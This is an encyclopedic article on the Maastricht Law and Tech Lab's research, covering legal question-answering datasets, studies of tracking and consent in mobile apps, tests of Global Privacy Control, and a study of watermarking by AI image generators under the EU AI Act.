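# The Maastricht Law and Tech Lab and its research on the EU AI Act

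## The lab's founding, people and first research on legal texts

The Law and Tech Lab is a research group of lawyers and computer scientists at Maastricht University's Faculty of Law, in the Netherlands. It began with software for finding and analysing legal texts. Its researchers then turned to data protection and platform law, using technical measurements to check whether apps and online platforms follow the rules. Since 2024 they have applied the same approach to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

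### Founding, people and funding

Gijs van Dijck, Catalina Goanta and Marcel Schaper founded the lab in 2018, according to Maastricht University's *Maastricht Law and Tech Lab*, a feature published a little over a year later. In July 2019 the lab was already recruiting researchers to apply AI to case law, through its advertisement *The 'Digital Legal Studies' Experience*. Maastricht University's *Law and Tech Lab will be officially launched* announced an official launch event for 17 and 18 October 2019, and one of the speakers wrote about it on the second day on the blog Computational Legal Studies (2019).

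The lab grew from three people to about 15 employees and two PhD candidates in roughly its first year. One candidate had a law degree and was taking computer science courses, while the other had studied data science and was taking law courses. Several employees held a second appointment in a computing department.

Maastricht University's *Law and Tech Lab* page still listed Van Dijck as director in October 2026. He is a professor of private law who combines legal analysis with empirical and computational methods, according to the Netherlands eScience Center's *Vice-Chair of the Board* profile. Schaper came from tax law and business economics. Goanta has since moved to Utrecht University.

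Most of the lab members listed on Maastricht University's *People* page in July 2026 belonged to the private law department. One of them, Konrad Kollnig, previously measured privacy in mobile apps and now leads RegTech4AI, a project on technical tools for complying with and enforcing AI law. Gerasimos (Jerry) Spanakis and Rohan Nanda work in the university's Department of Advanced Computing Sciences, Spanakis on artificial intelligence and Nanda on data science. Hannes Westermann, an assistant professor of law and AI, previously developed JusticeBot, a program that helps people understand their legal rights. It has been used more than 50,000 times, according to the profile *Dr. Hannes Westermann* from the Brightlands Institute for Smart Society (BISS), a regular partner of the lab.

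Part of the money came from a national programme, the Sectorplan Digital Legal Studies. The Dutch government had set aside €6 million a year for the country's ten law faculties, which agreed on five research themes, including Digital Legal Studies, and divided them up. Tilburg University led Digital Legal Studies, with Maastricht, Radboud University and the University of Amsterdam as partners. The group has more than 50 researchers, according to Tilburg University's *Digital Legal Studies* page. Maastricht's share of the work was a research infrastructure: a database of court decisions and legislation, AI tools to analyse it, and legal questions for testing those tools.

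The programme ran from 2019 to 2025 according to the universities, or to 2024 according to the ministry. In June 2025 the official final evaluation, NWO's *Sectorplan Rechtsgeleerdheid en domeinplan Digitale SSH* (2025), recommended making the funding permanent. Eppo Bruins, then education minister, accepted the advice that August in a letter to parliament, Rijksoverheid's *Eindevaluatie Sectorplannen ronde I (2019-2024)* (2025). He kept the funds in the universities' regular government grant, divided as before, and ended the special monitoring, but asked the universities to go on spending the money on their chosen themes. Maastricht University's *Law Sector Plan Positively Evaluated* confirmed that Digital Legal Studies would continue at its law faculty.

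### Technology for law and law for technology

The lab divides its research into two directions. "Technology for Law" means using computing to study, practise or explain the law, such as a chatbot that tells tenants their legal position or software that searches thousands of judgments. "Law for Technology" is the more familiar field. It covers how the law should deal with new technology, for example who is liable when an automated system causes damage, or what a company may do with the data it collects. Van Dijck and Schaper thought that most universities already covered Law for Technology but neglected Technology for Law. The 2019 job advertisement clearly placed the lab's Digital Legal Studies work under Technology for Law.

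Case Law Explorer, one of the lab's early products, displays court decisions as a network, with a node for each case and a line for each citation, so that users can spot landmark cases and clusters. A student using the prototype found a judgment on damages after broken-off negotiations. Van Dijck told Maastricht University that all the experts had overlooked it.

Two EU laws matter most for the second direction. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018, requires organisations to have a legal ground for processing personal data, such as the person's consent, and gives people rights over the data that others hold about them. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. High-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can seriously affect health, safety or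 fundamental rights, and may enter the market only if they meet strict requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots and image generators, are subject to transparency duties, and most remaining uses face few new obligations or none. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The Act also distinguishes two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the bank is the deployer and the firm that sold it is the provider. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed some of its deadlines.

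### Finding the right statute

One example of the lab's work on legal texts is the Belgian Statutory Article Retrieval Dataset (BSARD). In *A Statutory Article Retrieval Dataset in French*, Louis and Spanakis (2022) describe the task, in which a program must find the articles of law relevant to a question asked in everyday words, such as whether a lease for life is legal.

This is harder than ordinary search for two reasons. People and statutes use different words, so a program that looks for matching terms will miss relevant articles. An article also rarely makes full sense on its own. The rules on ending an employment contract are usually in labour law, but if the worker is self-employed, the answer is probably in general contract law, and it may not be clear from the question which applies.

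Because the questions citizens ask about statutes are mostly not public, Louis and Spanakis worked with Droits Quotidiens, a Belgian organisation that explains the law to laypeople and receives around 4,000 emails a year from people with legal problems. Its six jurists, each a specialist in one field, identify common problems, write a "model" question for each in the words a layperson might use, look up the articles that answer it, and publish an explanation. The researchers obtained more than 3,200 of these questions with their references. They estimated the value of the labelling work at over €105,000, assuming ten minutes per question at €200 an hour.

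About a third of the questions were duplicates. Many of these differed only in the website's category tags, so the researchers added the tags to the text. This turned one question about fire detectors, for example, into separate questions for tenants and landlords in Brussels and Wallonia. The researchers also dropped every question whose references fell outside the 32 Belgian codes they had collected. That left 1,108 questions and 22,633 articles of law. (The figure of "100+" questions on Maastricht University's *Law and Tech research* page looks like a misprint for the paper's "1,100+".) The researchers used 886 questions for training and 222 for testing.

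They first tried word matching. BM25, the standard method of this kind, gives an article points for each word it shares with the question, with more points for rare words. They compared it with dense retrieval, in which a language model turns the question $q$ and each article $a$ into lists of numbers, the vectors $h_q$ and $h_a$. The score of an article is the similarity of the two vectors:

$$s(q,a) = \mathrm{sim}(h_q, h_a)$$

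Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity measure such as the dot product. The program computes the vectors of all the articles in advance. When a question comes in, it computes the question's vector and sorts the articles by score. An article can score highly without sharing a word with the question if the model has learned to place their vectors close together.

Training is what teaches it to do so. For each question the researchers took one relevant article $a^+$ and a set of irrelevant ones $A^-$, and adjusted the model to reduce the loss

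$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,a^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A^- \cup \{a^+\}} e^{s(q,a)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply differences in score count. The loss is small when the relevant article scores far above the others, so training pulls the matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. The irrelevant articles cost nothing to find, since the researchers took those belonging to other questions in the same training batch.

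Their main measure was recall at $k$, which is the share of the articles marked relevant to a question by the jurists that appear among the program's first $k$ results, averaged over the questions. If a question has four relevant articles and three of them are in the first 100 results, its recall at 100 is 75%. Louis and Spanakis chose large values of $k$ because the number of relevant articles per question varies so much. The median is two, but one question has 109.

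| Method | Model trained on BSARD? | Recall at 100 (%) | Recall at 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching) | No | 40.1 | 59.3 |
| BM25 (word matching) | No | 51.3 | 64.7 |
| word2vec vectors | No | 49.4 | 71.6 |
| fastText vectors | No | 32.9 | 49.3 |
| CamemBERT vectors | No | 4.2 | 12.8 |
| CamemBERT, one model for questions and articles | Yes | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| CamemBERT, separate models for each | Yes | 74.8 | 83.4 |

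Picking 100 articles at random would give a recall of about 0.4%. CamemBERT, a language model pre-trained on French web pages, was nearly useless for this task without further training. After training on fewer than 900 labelled questions, it outperformed every other method in the comparison, which suggests that the main shortage was of jurists' labels. To address that shortage, the lab has been building LAWNOTATION, a shared platform for annotating legal documents, with other Dutch universities since 2022.

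At a recall of 74.8%, a list of 100 articles still misses about a quarter of the relevant ones, and 100 articles is too many for a tenant to read. The benchmark also leaves out decrees and ordinances, so some questions lost part of their answer. Other questions can't be fully answered from statutes. Louis and Spanakis give the example of a landlord who wants to evict noisy tenants and would have to look in court decisions to find out how much noise is too much.

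### Using the structure of the law

The next paper, *Finding the Law* (Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis, 2023), addressed the problem of context. It found that legal experts rely heavily on the headings of books, titles, chapters and sections when they search. A dense retriever that treats each article as a separate text ignores these headings.

Their system, G-DSR, adds it back in two steps. First, a retriever like the one above produces a vector for every article and heading. The researchers then arrange the vectors in a tree that follows the structure of the legislation, and a graph neural network updates each vector by mixing in its neighbours' vectors, weighting each neighbour by a learned amount. After three rounds, an article's vector also contains information about its chapter and the surrounding provisions. As before, training moves the vectors of questions closer to those of relevant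 articles.

On BSARD's test questions, G-DSR reached a recall at 100 of 84.3%, against 49.3% for BM25 and 77.9% for a dense retriever that other developers had already trained on some 90,000 French question-and-text pairs. The lab's own retriever started at 77.1%, and most of the gain came from about 118,000 artificial questions, five for each article, that a language model had generated. These raised recall to 82.7%, and the graph of the law's structure added the other 1.6 points.

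The graph did improve the order of the results, although the researchers had set out to improve recall. Mean average precision, which is higher when relevant articles appear near the top, rose from 35.3% to 47.1%. Even so, the researchers described the system as "not yet ready for practical use", partly because someone given the right article may still be unable to understand or apply it.

### From articles to answers

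In *Interpretable Long-Form Legal Question Answering with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis (2023) next had a language model write the explanation. They extended BSARD into a dataset called LLeQA, which has 1,868 questions, 27,942 articles and, for every question, the full answer written by the jurists of Droits Quotidiens. The questions average 15 words and the answers 264. The answers are long because a short question leaves out facts such as age or marital status, so the jurists have to cover each possibility.

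The system works in two stages, which the researchers call "retrieve-then-read". A dense retriever picks the five highest-scoring articles, and a language model uses them to answer the question. The model must also list the paragraphs it relied on so that the reader can check them. The researchers asked for paragraph markers because free-text explanations from language models tend to contain convincing but made-up justifications.

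On the development questions, the trained retriever placed 48.6% of the relevant articles in its top five, far more than BM25's 17.4%. The language models still often had to answer without all the relevant law. Four open models, each with seven billion parameters, wrote the answers. The best scored 20.4 out of 100 on METEOR, which measures how closely a text overlaps with a reference answer. No model scored above 3.5 out of 100 for matching the experts' paragraph references.

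METEOR does not distinguish a correct deadline from an invented one, so the researchers also read ten answers closely. Two of the models wrote excellent French that seemed to address the question, but many of the facts, dates, sources and conditions appeared to be made up. Ten answers are too few to show how common such errors are. The paper says in one place that the answers "frequently" contain errors and in another that they "occasionally" do, while Louis said "often" in Maastricht University's *Law & Tech Lab aims accessible legal advice for everyone with AI*. The paper warns that people who trust such a system too early could make their legal problems worse, and the researchers restricted the dataset to research use.

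All these scores are now out of date. In the same year, *Explicitly Integrating Judgment Prediction with Legal Document Retrieval* (2023) reported better results than G-DSR on BSARD by having a model generate the identifier of the right article instead of comparing vectors. Those identifiers follow the hierarchy of the Belgian codes, so the new method still uses the law's structure, as the lab's did. *QABISAR* (2024) used BSARD to test a retriever that learns from the links between questions and articles. In more recent work such as *LegalMALR* (2026), on Chinese statutes, language models reformulate the question, search repeatedly and re-order the results. The LLeQA results came from small open models from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would invent a legal source. The dataset can be used to measure this, provided that someone who knows the law reads the answers.

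### Legal aid projects since 2024

The lab now groups this research under Free the Law, a project that has run since 2024. Maastricht University's *Research* page lists Westermann, Spanakis, van Dijck and Louis among the project's members, though Louis has since left the lab. The researchers still work on retrieval. They are studying hybrid search for fields that lack good training data, and they use AI to help people describe the facts of their problem more fully before the search begins. They are also testing large language models combined with legal expertise to give legal information and fill in forms. Other work in the project covers automatic summaries of court decisions and generative AI for resolving disputes. The page doesn't include results for these activities.

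A second project, "Am AI Right?", is a collaboration between the lab and BISS with a grant from NWO, the Dutch Research Council. Maastricht University's *NWO fund for 'Am AI Right?'* lists three research questions. The first is how laypeople actually ask legal questions, which BSARD does not show because jurists imitating laypeople wrote its questions. Those questions are short and clear, and each concerns a problem that a lawyer has already identified. Someone with a real legal problem may leave out the decisive fact or ask about the wrong thing. The second question is how different ways of asking affect the quality of the legal rules that an AI system retrieves. The third is how to train AI to give information that is legally valid and that different groups of people can understand.

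## Measuring privacy in apps and power on online platforms

The legal aid projects help people learn their rights. The lab also studies whether companies respect those rights online, which is hard for users to check. Shoppers don't know what price a website offered the previous visitor, and phone owners can't see which companies an app contacts in the background.

### Mystery shopping and consumer law

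Online sellers build profiles of their visitors to personalise prices, advertisements and offers. This can help people find what they want, but it can also manipulate or discriminate against them. EU law prohibits unfair commercial practices, and in 2020 and 2021 Caroline Cauffman and Pedro Hernández Serrano studied whether software could detect sellers who use them.

In ordinary mystery shopping, an inspector poses as a customer. Maastricht University's *Using AI for consumer protection* describes a version in which AI would generate the customers as "personas", fake identities under which researchers and consumer authorities could browse the web. A bot would visit a shop as each persona in turn and record what the shop showed it. If two personas differed only in the age their browsing history suggested, and the shop quoted them different prices, that would be evidence of pricing by age.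 Authorities could use the same method to look for techniques that make it harder for consumers to reach an informed decision.

A persona only works if it fools the seller's trackers, and one of the project's questions was how to do this legally and ethically. The project was a feasibility study with an NWO grant. Maastricht University lists it as completed but gives no results.

The lab was also building contacts with consumer authorities. On 15 October 2020 it held a webinar with the Swedish Consumer Agency and its scientific council. According to Maastricht University's *Consumers and businesses in digital markets* (2020), 470 people registered and 322 watched live. The speakers included officials from the Danish, Dutch and British authorities, a European Commission cabinet expert, representatives of Swedish business, and Harry Brignull, the founder of darkpatterns.org, a website about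 interfaces that trick their users. Goanta and four younger researchers organised the webinar for the lab. They wanted it to start a long-term collaboration with authorities on monitoring digital markets and enforcing consumer law.

### How trackers work and how to detect them

The lab's research on apps builds on work that Konrad Kollnig did at the University of Oxford before he came to Maastricht. *A Fait Accompli* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) measured how many Android apps ask for consent before letting other companies track users.

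Most of this tracking comes from ready-made libraries, made by companies such as Google and Facebook, that developers add to show advertisements or to learn how people use the app. The library sends data about the user to the company that made it. Many apps contain the same library, and each Android phone has an advertising identifier, the AdID, so the company can link one person's behaviour across apps. A library also has the same permissions as the app that contains it. If you let a maps app access your location, the trackers inside it can access your location too.

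Researchers have two main ways to find trackers. One is static analysis, in which they decompile the app and search its code for known libraries without running it. This works for very large samples. An earlier study of nearly a million apps found that about 90% could share data with Google and 40% with Facebook. But static analysis can't show what data an app actually sends, and it detects consent poorly because developers program consent screens in many different ways.

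The alternative is to run the app and record its network traffic, which is a form of dynamic analysis. This shows which companies the app actually contacts, and when. But it misses tracking in parts of the app that don't run during the test, and researchers may mistake the phone's own background traffic for the app's.

### How many apps ask for consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The user must actively give it, so a pre-ticked box is not enough. The GDPR also allows companies to process data on other grounds, including their own "legitimate interests", but Kollnig and colleagues gave two reasons why tracking companies can't rely on that ground. Large-scale tracking across services and devices, mostly without people's knowledge, is unlikely to pass the balancing test it requires. A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, also requires consent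 before anyone stores or reads data on a user's device, unless this is technically necessary, so the app has to ask before tracking starts.

The researchers drew a random sample of 1,297 free apps from 1.63 million they had found on the UK Google Play Store. In August 2020 they installed each app on a phone and ran it for 15 seconds without using it, apart from closing full-screen advertisements. They recorded which internet addresses it contacted, compared these with lists of known trackers, and took a screenshot to check for a consent request. If the app asked for consent, they agreed and recorded its traffic again. They excluded 96 apps that had no working interface, which left 1,201.

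At launch, 71.3% of these apps contacted at least one known tracker address, and 58.6% contacted Google. Only 9.9% asked for any kind of consent, and most of those gave users no real choice because they either offered only an "accept" button or closed when the user refused. Just 42 apps (3.5%) let users refuse and keep using the app. Even these contacted an average of 5.2 tracker addresses before the user chose anything, and the number rose to 7.5 after a refusal. In 37 of the 42, the choice covered only personalised advertising.

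This study is the source of the statement on Maastricht University's research page that fewer than 10% of mobile apps meet the minimum legal requirements for consent. The statement is slightly imprecise, because 9.9% is the share of apps that asked for any agreement at all, including plainly invalid requests. The share that met the legal standard must have been much lower. The 9.9% is also a share of all apps, including the more than a quarter that contacted no known tracker in the test and may not have needed consent. Of the 856 apps that did contact trackers, at most about 14% asked for agreement, so the conclusion that most apps ignored the rule still holds.

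Kollnig and colleagues, who did not put all the blame on developers, also read the documentation of the 13 most common tracking libraries. Eleven of the companies behind them told developers to obtain consent from European users, but only three of the 13 step-by-step installation guides mentioned consent, and only two libraries showed a consent screen by default. A third, Facebook Ads, relied on a setting in the user's Facebook account that allowed personalised advertising unless the user switched it off. A developer who followed the guide for Google Analytics would have installed a working tracker with no consent request. In Maastricht University's *Artificial intelligence and the law*, Kollnig suggests that regulators could help by publishing example code and model consent forms on GitHub, where programmers would find them.

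### Objections to the app measurements

Contact with an address on a tracker list does not prove tracking, because the address may also serve other purposes. Kollnig and colleagues reply that the company itself chose to use that address for tracking. They recorded which addresses the apps contacted but did not examine what the apps sent, partly because about half of the apps used a security technique that makes the traffic hard to decrypt.

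Fifteen seconds is also very short. The researchers note that longer use could reveal more tracking, and that they left out Google traffic they couldn't attribute to a particular app. For both reasons, their tracking figures are probably too low. The study would have missed any requests for consent that came later, but if an app had already contacted trackers, such a request would usually have been too late.

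A more basic objection is that consent does little to protect privacy, since hardly anyone reads privacy policies and people often have no real alternative to a service. Kollnig and colleagues accept much of this criticism, but they wanted to know whether companies follow the consent rule, whatever its merits.

Kollnig's Oxford doctoral thesis, "Regulatory technologies for the study of data and platform power in the app economy", extended this research to a dataset of 2.5 million apps. In the subset he tested, 70% sent data to third parties before asking for consent and fewer than 3% complied fully, close to the 2021 results. The thesis won the Council of Europe's Stefano Rodotà Award. Kollnig told the university that the evidence is "not robust enough to mount a legal challenge" but does show a serious and far-reaching problem. A survey of this kind can help a regulator decide where to investigate,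 but to act against a particular company, the regulator would still need to establish what data the company's app sent and on what legal ground.

A larger study by Trung Tin Nguyen and others gave a lower figure, with 24,838 of 86,163 apps (29%) sending personal data without explicit prior consent, according to *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (Zimmeck, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026). The lower figure doesn't mean that apps had improved, because Nguyen's team counted apps that sent personal data, while Kollnig's counted those that contacted a tracker.

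Kollnig also built TrackerControl, an app that monitors tracking in other apps and has helped millions of people, according to the university. In the GreaseX project, he and Siddhartha Datta of Oxford use machine learning to change the interfaces of apps and websites on the user's own device. People could then remove what they find harmful or manipulative without waiting for the platform to act.

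### Global Privacy Control on Android

Unlike European law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets companies sell or share personal data for advertising until the user opts out. Opting out on every website separately takes a lot of time, so Global Privacy Control (GPC) automates it. The browser attaches a short signal to each request it sends, and companies covered by the law must treat this signal as a valid opt-out. California has required this since January 2021, and Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon have followed.

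The law also applies to apps, but Android has no GPC setting. Since 2023 the lab has studied the consequences with Sebastian Zimmeck, a computer scientist at Wesleyan University and an editor of the GPC specification. Their 2026 paper reports two experiments with popular free apps.

For one study, the researchers selected 100 apps whose privacy policies told Californians they had the right to opt out. In July and August 2025, they searched each app for a way to do so.

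| What the app offered | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| A setting to opt out of the sale or sharing of data | 30 |
| A general opt-out that did not mention this right | 8 |
| A form to fill in | 10 |
| Only a link to a privacy policy | 45 |
| No opt-out and no privacy policy | 7 |

Zimmeck and colleagues counted the 48 apps in the top three rows as having the required setting. This is generous, as eight of them never mentioned the right. Some of the 45 privacy policies may have led to an opt-out, but the researchers did not follow those links because the law requires a "clear and conspicuous" link. The settings also didn't always work. Two of the 14 apps that used the advertising network Vungle still sent Vungle a signal that the user had opted in after the researchers had opted out.

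The other experiment, from October 2023, tested the GPC signal on 1,811 apps. The researchers routed the phone's traffic through a laptop that added the signal to every request. They ran each app with and without the signal, and with and without access to the AdID. If an app respected the opt-out, it should have passed the opt-out on to advertising networks, contacted fewer trackers or shared fewer identifiers. Almost nothing changed. Without the signal and with the AdID available, 339 apps sent Vungle a status of opted in and 23 sent a status of opted out. With the signal on and the AdID off, the numbers were 338 and 26.

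The CCPA covers only businesses above a certain size, so not all of these apps fall under it. Almost all of the apps (1,787) contacted advertising companies that trade in personal data. In a random sample of 83 privacy policies, 60 indicated that the operator was a business covered by the law. The researchers estimated from these two figures that 62% to 81% of the apps had to offer an opt-out.

Android phones don't send the signal, so developers could object that they had no reason to prepare for it. Zimmeck and colleagues answer that the right to opt out applies to every device that connects to the internet, and that apps can read the signal just as websites do. They call the experiment a "readiness test". Its results are better evidence of Android's lack of support than of how developers would treat a signal they expected. The researchers also see the platform as the main problem, and they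 propose that Google turn the existing AdID setting into a legally binding opt-out. They acknowledge that they can't see data that companies exchange between their own servers, and that an advertising network might receive an opt-out and ignore it.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required an opt-out setting in mobile operating systems. A later law requires one in browsers from January 2027 but does not cover apps.

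Maastricht University's research page says the project involves working closely with regulators. One documented contact came through Zimmeck, who, with Goldberg and other colleagues, briefed the board of California's privacy agency on 6 August 2026. Their slides, *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg et al., 2026), list five enforcement cases involving Global Privacy Control (GPC), from Sephora in 2022 to Disney and PlayOn Sports in 2026. According to Mondaq's *Feedback on frictionless opt outs*, the agency was already considering changes to its rules on such signals and had invited comments until 6 April.

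In a May 2026 paper, summarised in PPC Land's *GPC could cut EU consent banners but law must catch up first* (2026), Zimmeck, Kollnig and four other researchers also examined whether GPC could replace some of Europe's consent banners. They concluded that the signal can refuse or withdraw consent under the GDPR but can't give it. It also doesn't cover tracking by the website itself, so many banners would have to stay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88b, that would make automatic privacy signals binding. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, and in August 2026 Zimmeck still described its future as uncertain.

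### CoCoDa and access to platform data

The CoCoDa project ("concentration of control and data") treats online threats to privacy and freedom of information as symptoms of a few dominant platforms holding most of the data and making most of the decisions. Kollnig and van Dijck work on it with Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen, Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux of the University of Lausanne and Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute. The lab's research page gives the start date as 2024 in one place and 2025 in another, and lists no publications for the project. Kollnig is one of the project's leaders and has written a book on more resilient digital infrastructure, according to *Konrad Kollnig*, a speaker profile from the European data protection conference CPDP.

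Researchers can study a platform from the outside by collecting its public pages, testing how it responds to different inputs or analysing its traffic. Platforms can restrict all of these methods, and researchers have little legal protection when they use them. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data that is already public, though platforms may still screen applicants. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), researchers outside the EU can apply too, but they must belong to a non-profit institution and study systemic risks to the EU.

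The detailed rules for internal data date only from July 2025. Applicants must disclose their funding, any conflicts of interest and their plans for handling the data, and national regulators oversee the process. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) predicts that the process will be slow, especially for the first requests. It also describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants and need grants to pay for the long application.

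CoCoDa argues that such legal rights could become meaningless in practice without technical support. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) shows why. Researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing what a platform collects and stores. For example, someone studying whether a video app recommends harmful content to teenagers might need a score that the company calculates for each video, but not know that the score exists. Measurements from the outside could help researchers make more precise requests, since an app's traffic reveals some of what the company collects.

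Researchers can also ask a platform's users for data. People can use their GDPR rights to download the data that a platform holds about them and donate part of it to a study. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) recommends this because, when platforms provide the data, they decide what is available, in how much detail and for what period. Donated data is also incomplete, because the download contains only portions of a user's history and the study covers only people who agree to take part.

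## The watermarking study and the duty to mark AI-generated images

The app studies measured compliance with laws that already applied, but the lab could start measuring compliance with the AI Act before its rules took effect. This work is part of Kollnig's RegTech4AI project. An AiNed Fellowship, a Dutch research grant, funds the project, according to Maastricht University's *AiNed Fellowship grant awarded to researcher at the Faculty of Law*. Kollnig planned to hire four PhD candidates and a postdoc from law, computer science and possibly psychology.

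Kollnig believes regulators don't properly enforce the existing rules for digital technology. Compliance takes extra staff, he told Maastricht University, so companies with no economic incentive to follow the law "probably won't bother". His explanation fits the finding that only about one in ten apps asked for consent two years after the GDPR took effect.

Bram Rijsbosch, a PhD candidate on the project, is the first author of its study of AI-generated images. He previously worked on negotiating and implementing the AI Act at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (Maastricht University, *Bram Rijsbosch*). He posted the study as a preprint with van Dijck and Kollnig in March 2025, and they revised it in June, as *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), and again in October. The journal Policy & Internet published it as *Missing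 the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026).

### Marking and labelling under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes two separate duties that matter for images. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. This duty covers images, video, audio and text, however harmless the content. Standard editing, such as removing red eyes from a photo, is exempt. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

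Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content of a deep fake. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so an invisible mark is not enough.

The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic picture of an invented person can therefore be a deep fake, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

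Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. That grace period, which did not cover deep fake labels, has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

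### How marks work and how they get lost

An image file contains other data besides the pixels, and this metadata can include a line naming the AI tool that made the image. Such a mark is easy to add and easy to remove. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploaded pictures to save bandwidth and protect privacy, so the mark can disappear even when no one is trying to hide the image's origin.

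An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), has developed a standard that adds a cryptographic signature to an image's metadata. Anyone who receives the image can use the signature to check whether someone has altered the metadata. But the signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the metadata. An image without C2PA data may therefore have come from an ordinary camera, or an AI system may have generated it and someone later removed the metadata.

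An invisible watermark is in the pixels, so it survives when the metadata is lost. In one simple method, software changes the last binary digit of some pixel values, for example from 200 to 201. Nobody can see the difference, but compressing the image again can destroy the watermark. Hiding the watermark in the mathematical representation that image compression uses is more robust but takes more computing power. Developers of diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, can also hide a pattern in the noise the model starts from. In each case, reading the watermark requires the matching detector. Meta reported using an invisible watermark but did not share the model that detects it.

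Digital fingerprinting usually leaves the image unchanged. Software computes a code from the image's content and stores it in a database. Someone who later finds the image can recompute the code and look for a match. YouTube finds copyrighted material this way. The file contains no mark that someone could remove, but the method only works if the company stored the code and lets others search the database. A fingerprint or watermark can also help recover C2PA metadata that someone has removed, which is why Rijsbosch and colleagues consider a combination of techniques more robust.

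### Who has to mark the image

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. With image generators, the model and the interface often come from different companies, so Rijsbosch and colleagues worked out who has the marking duty in four common arrangements.

The simplest case is an end-to-end system, in which one company trains the model and offers it to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. That company is the provider, and it can build a watermark into the model itself.

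Other companies build an app that runs on someone else's model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. The app company is the provider and has to mark the images, although it doesn't control the model. It can use a marking feature from the model's developer, or add its own metadata or watermark after the image is generated.

Systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are harder to classify. By default, the platform adds a small tool to the pages of public models so that visitors can generate images there. Hugging Face supplies the interface but has no control over the model, and the researchers thought the platform was arguably the provider in some of these cases. Developers can also run their own apps on the platform, using a feature called Spaces.

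Companies in the fourth group offer another developer's model under their own brand without naming the model, and they are providers too. Releasing a system as open source does not exempt anyone from Article 50.

In the June 2025 version of the study, the researchers also treated most of these companies as deployers, which would make them responsible for labelling deep fakes. In its guidelines, the European Commission instead treats the professional user as the deployer, for example a company that generates a fake celebrity for an advertisement. People who make deep fakes for purely personal reasons don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media. On this reading, a company that only offers an image generator has to mark the images but doesn't have to label the deep fakes its customers make, so the study's figures on labels are a poor measure of compliance with Article 50(4).

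### Testing 50 image generators

The researchers chose most of the 50 systems from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. They also took the five most downloaded image models that had the built-in tool and five trending Spaces from Hugging Face.

The researchers asked each system for at least two images. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deep fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused, they asked for a deep fake of the river Maas flooding Maastricht instead. The first prompt was meant to be neutral, but under the Commission's later guidelines a realistic picture of an invented student could also be a deep fake, depending on how someone used it.

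They then looked for signs of machine-readable marking in each system's documentation, any public code, and the images. They built and published a tool that reads an image's metadata, checks for C2PA data and runs two watermark detectors, one for Google's watermark and one for an open-source watermark that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use in some of their models. The researchers looked for visible labels by eye.

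| Type of system | Systems tested | With machine-readable marking | Marking found in only some images | With a visible label | Label that users could not remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Using a model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| On Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another developer's model under own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

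Nineteen systems (38%) had machine-readable marking and nine (18%) had a visible label. The June 2025 abstract gives 8% for visible labels, which matches the four systems whose users couldn't remove the label by ticking a box or paying. The October version, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), and the published article both give 18%, although the underlying results did not change.

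The researchers describe the marking in all 19 systems as "adequate" in their abstract, which is generous, since five of the systems marked only some of their images. Another six used only ordinary metadata, which the researchers themselves doubt is robust enough for the AI Act. Of the remaining eight systems, 16% of all those studied, five used C2PA metadata, while DreamStudio, Gemini and ChatBox used an invisible watermark.

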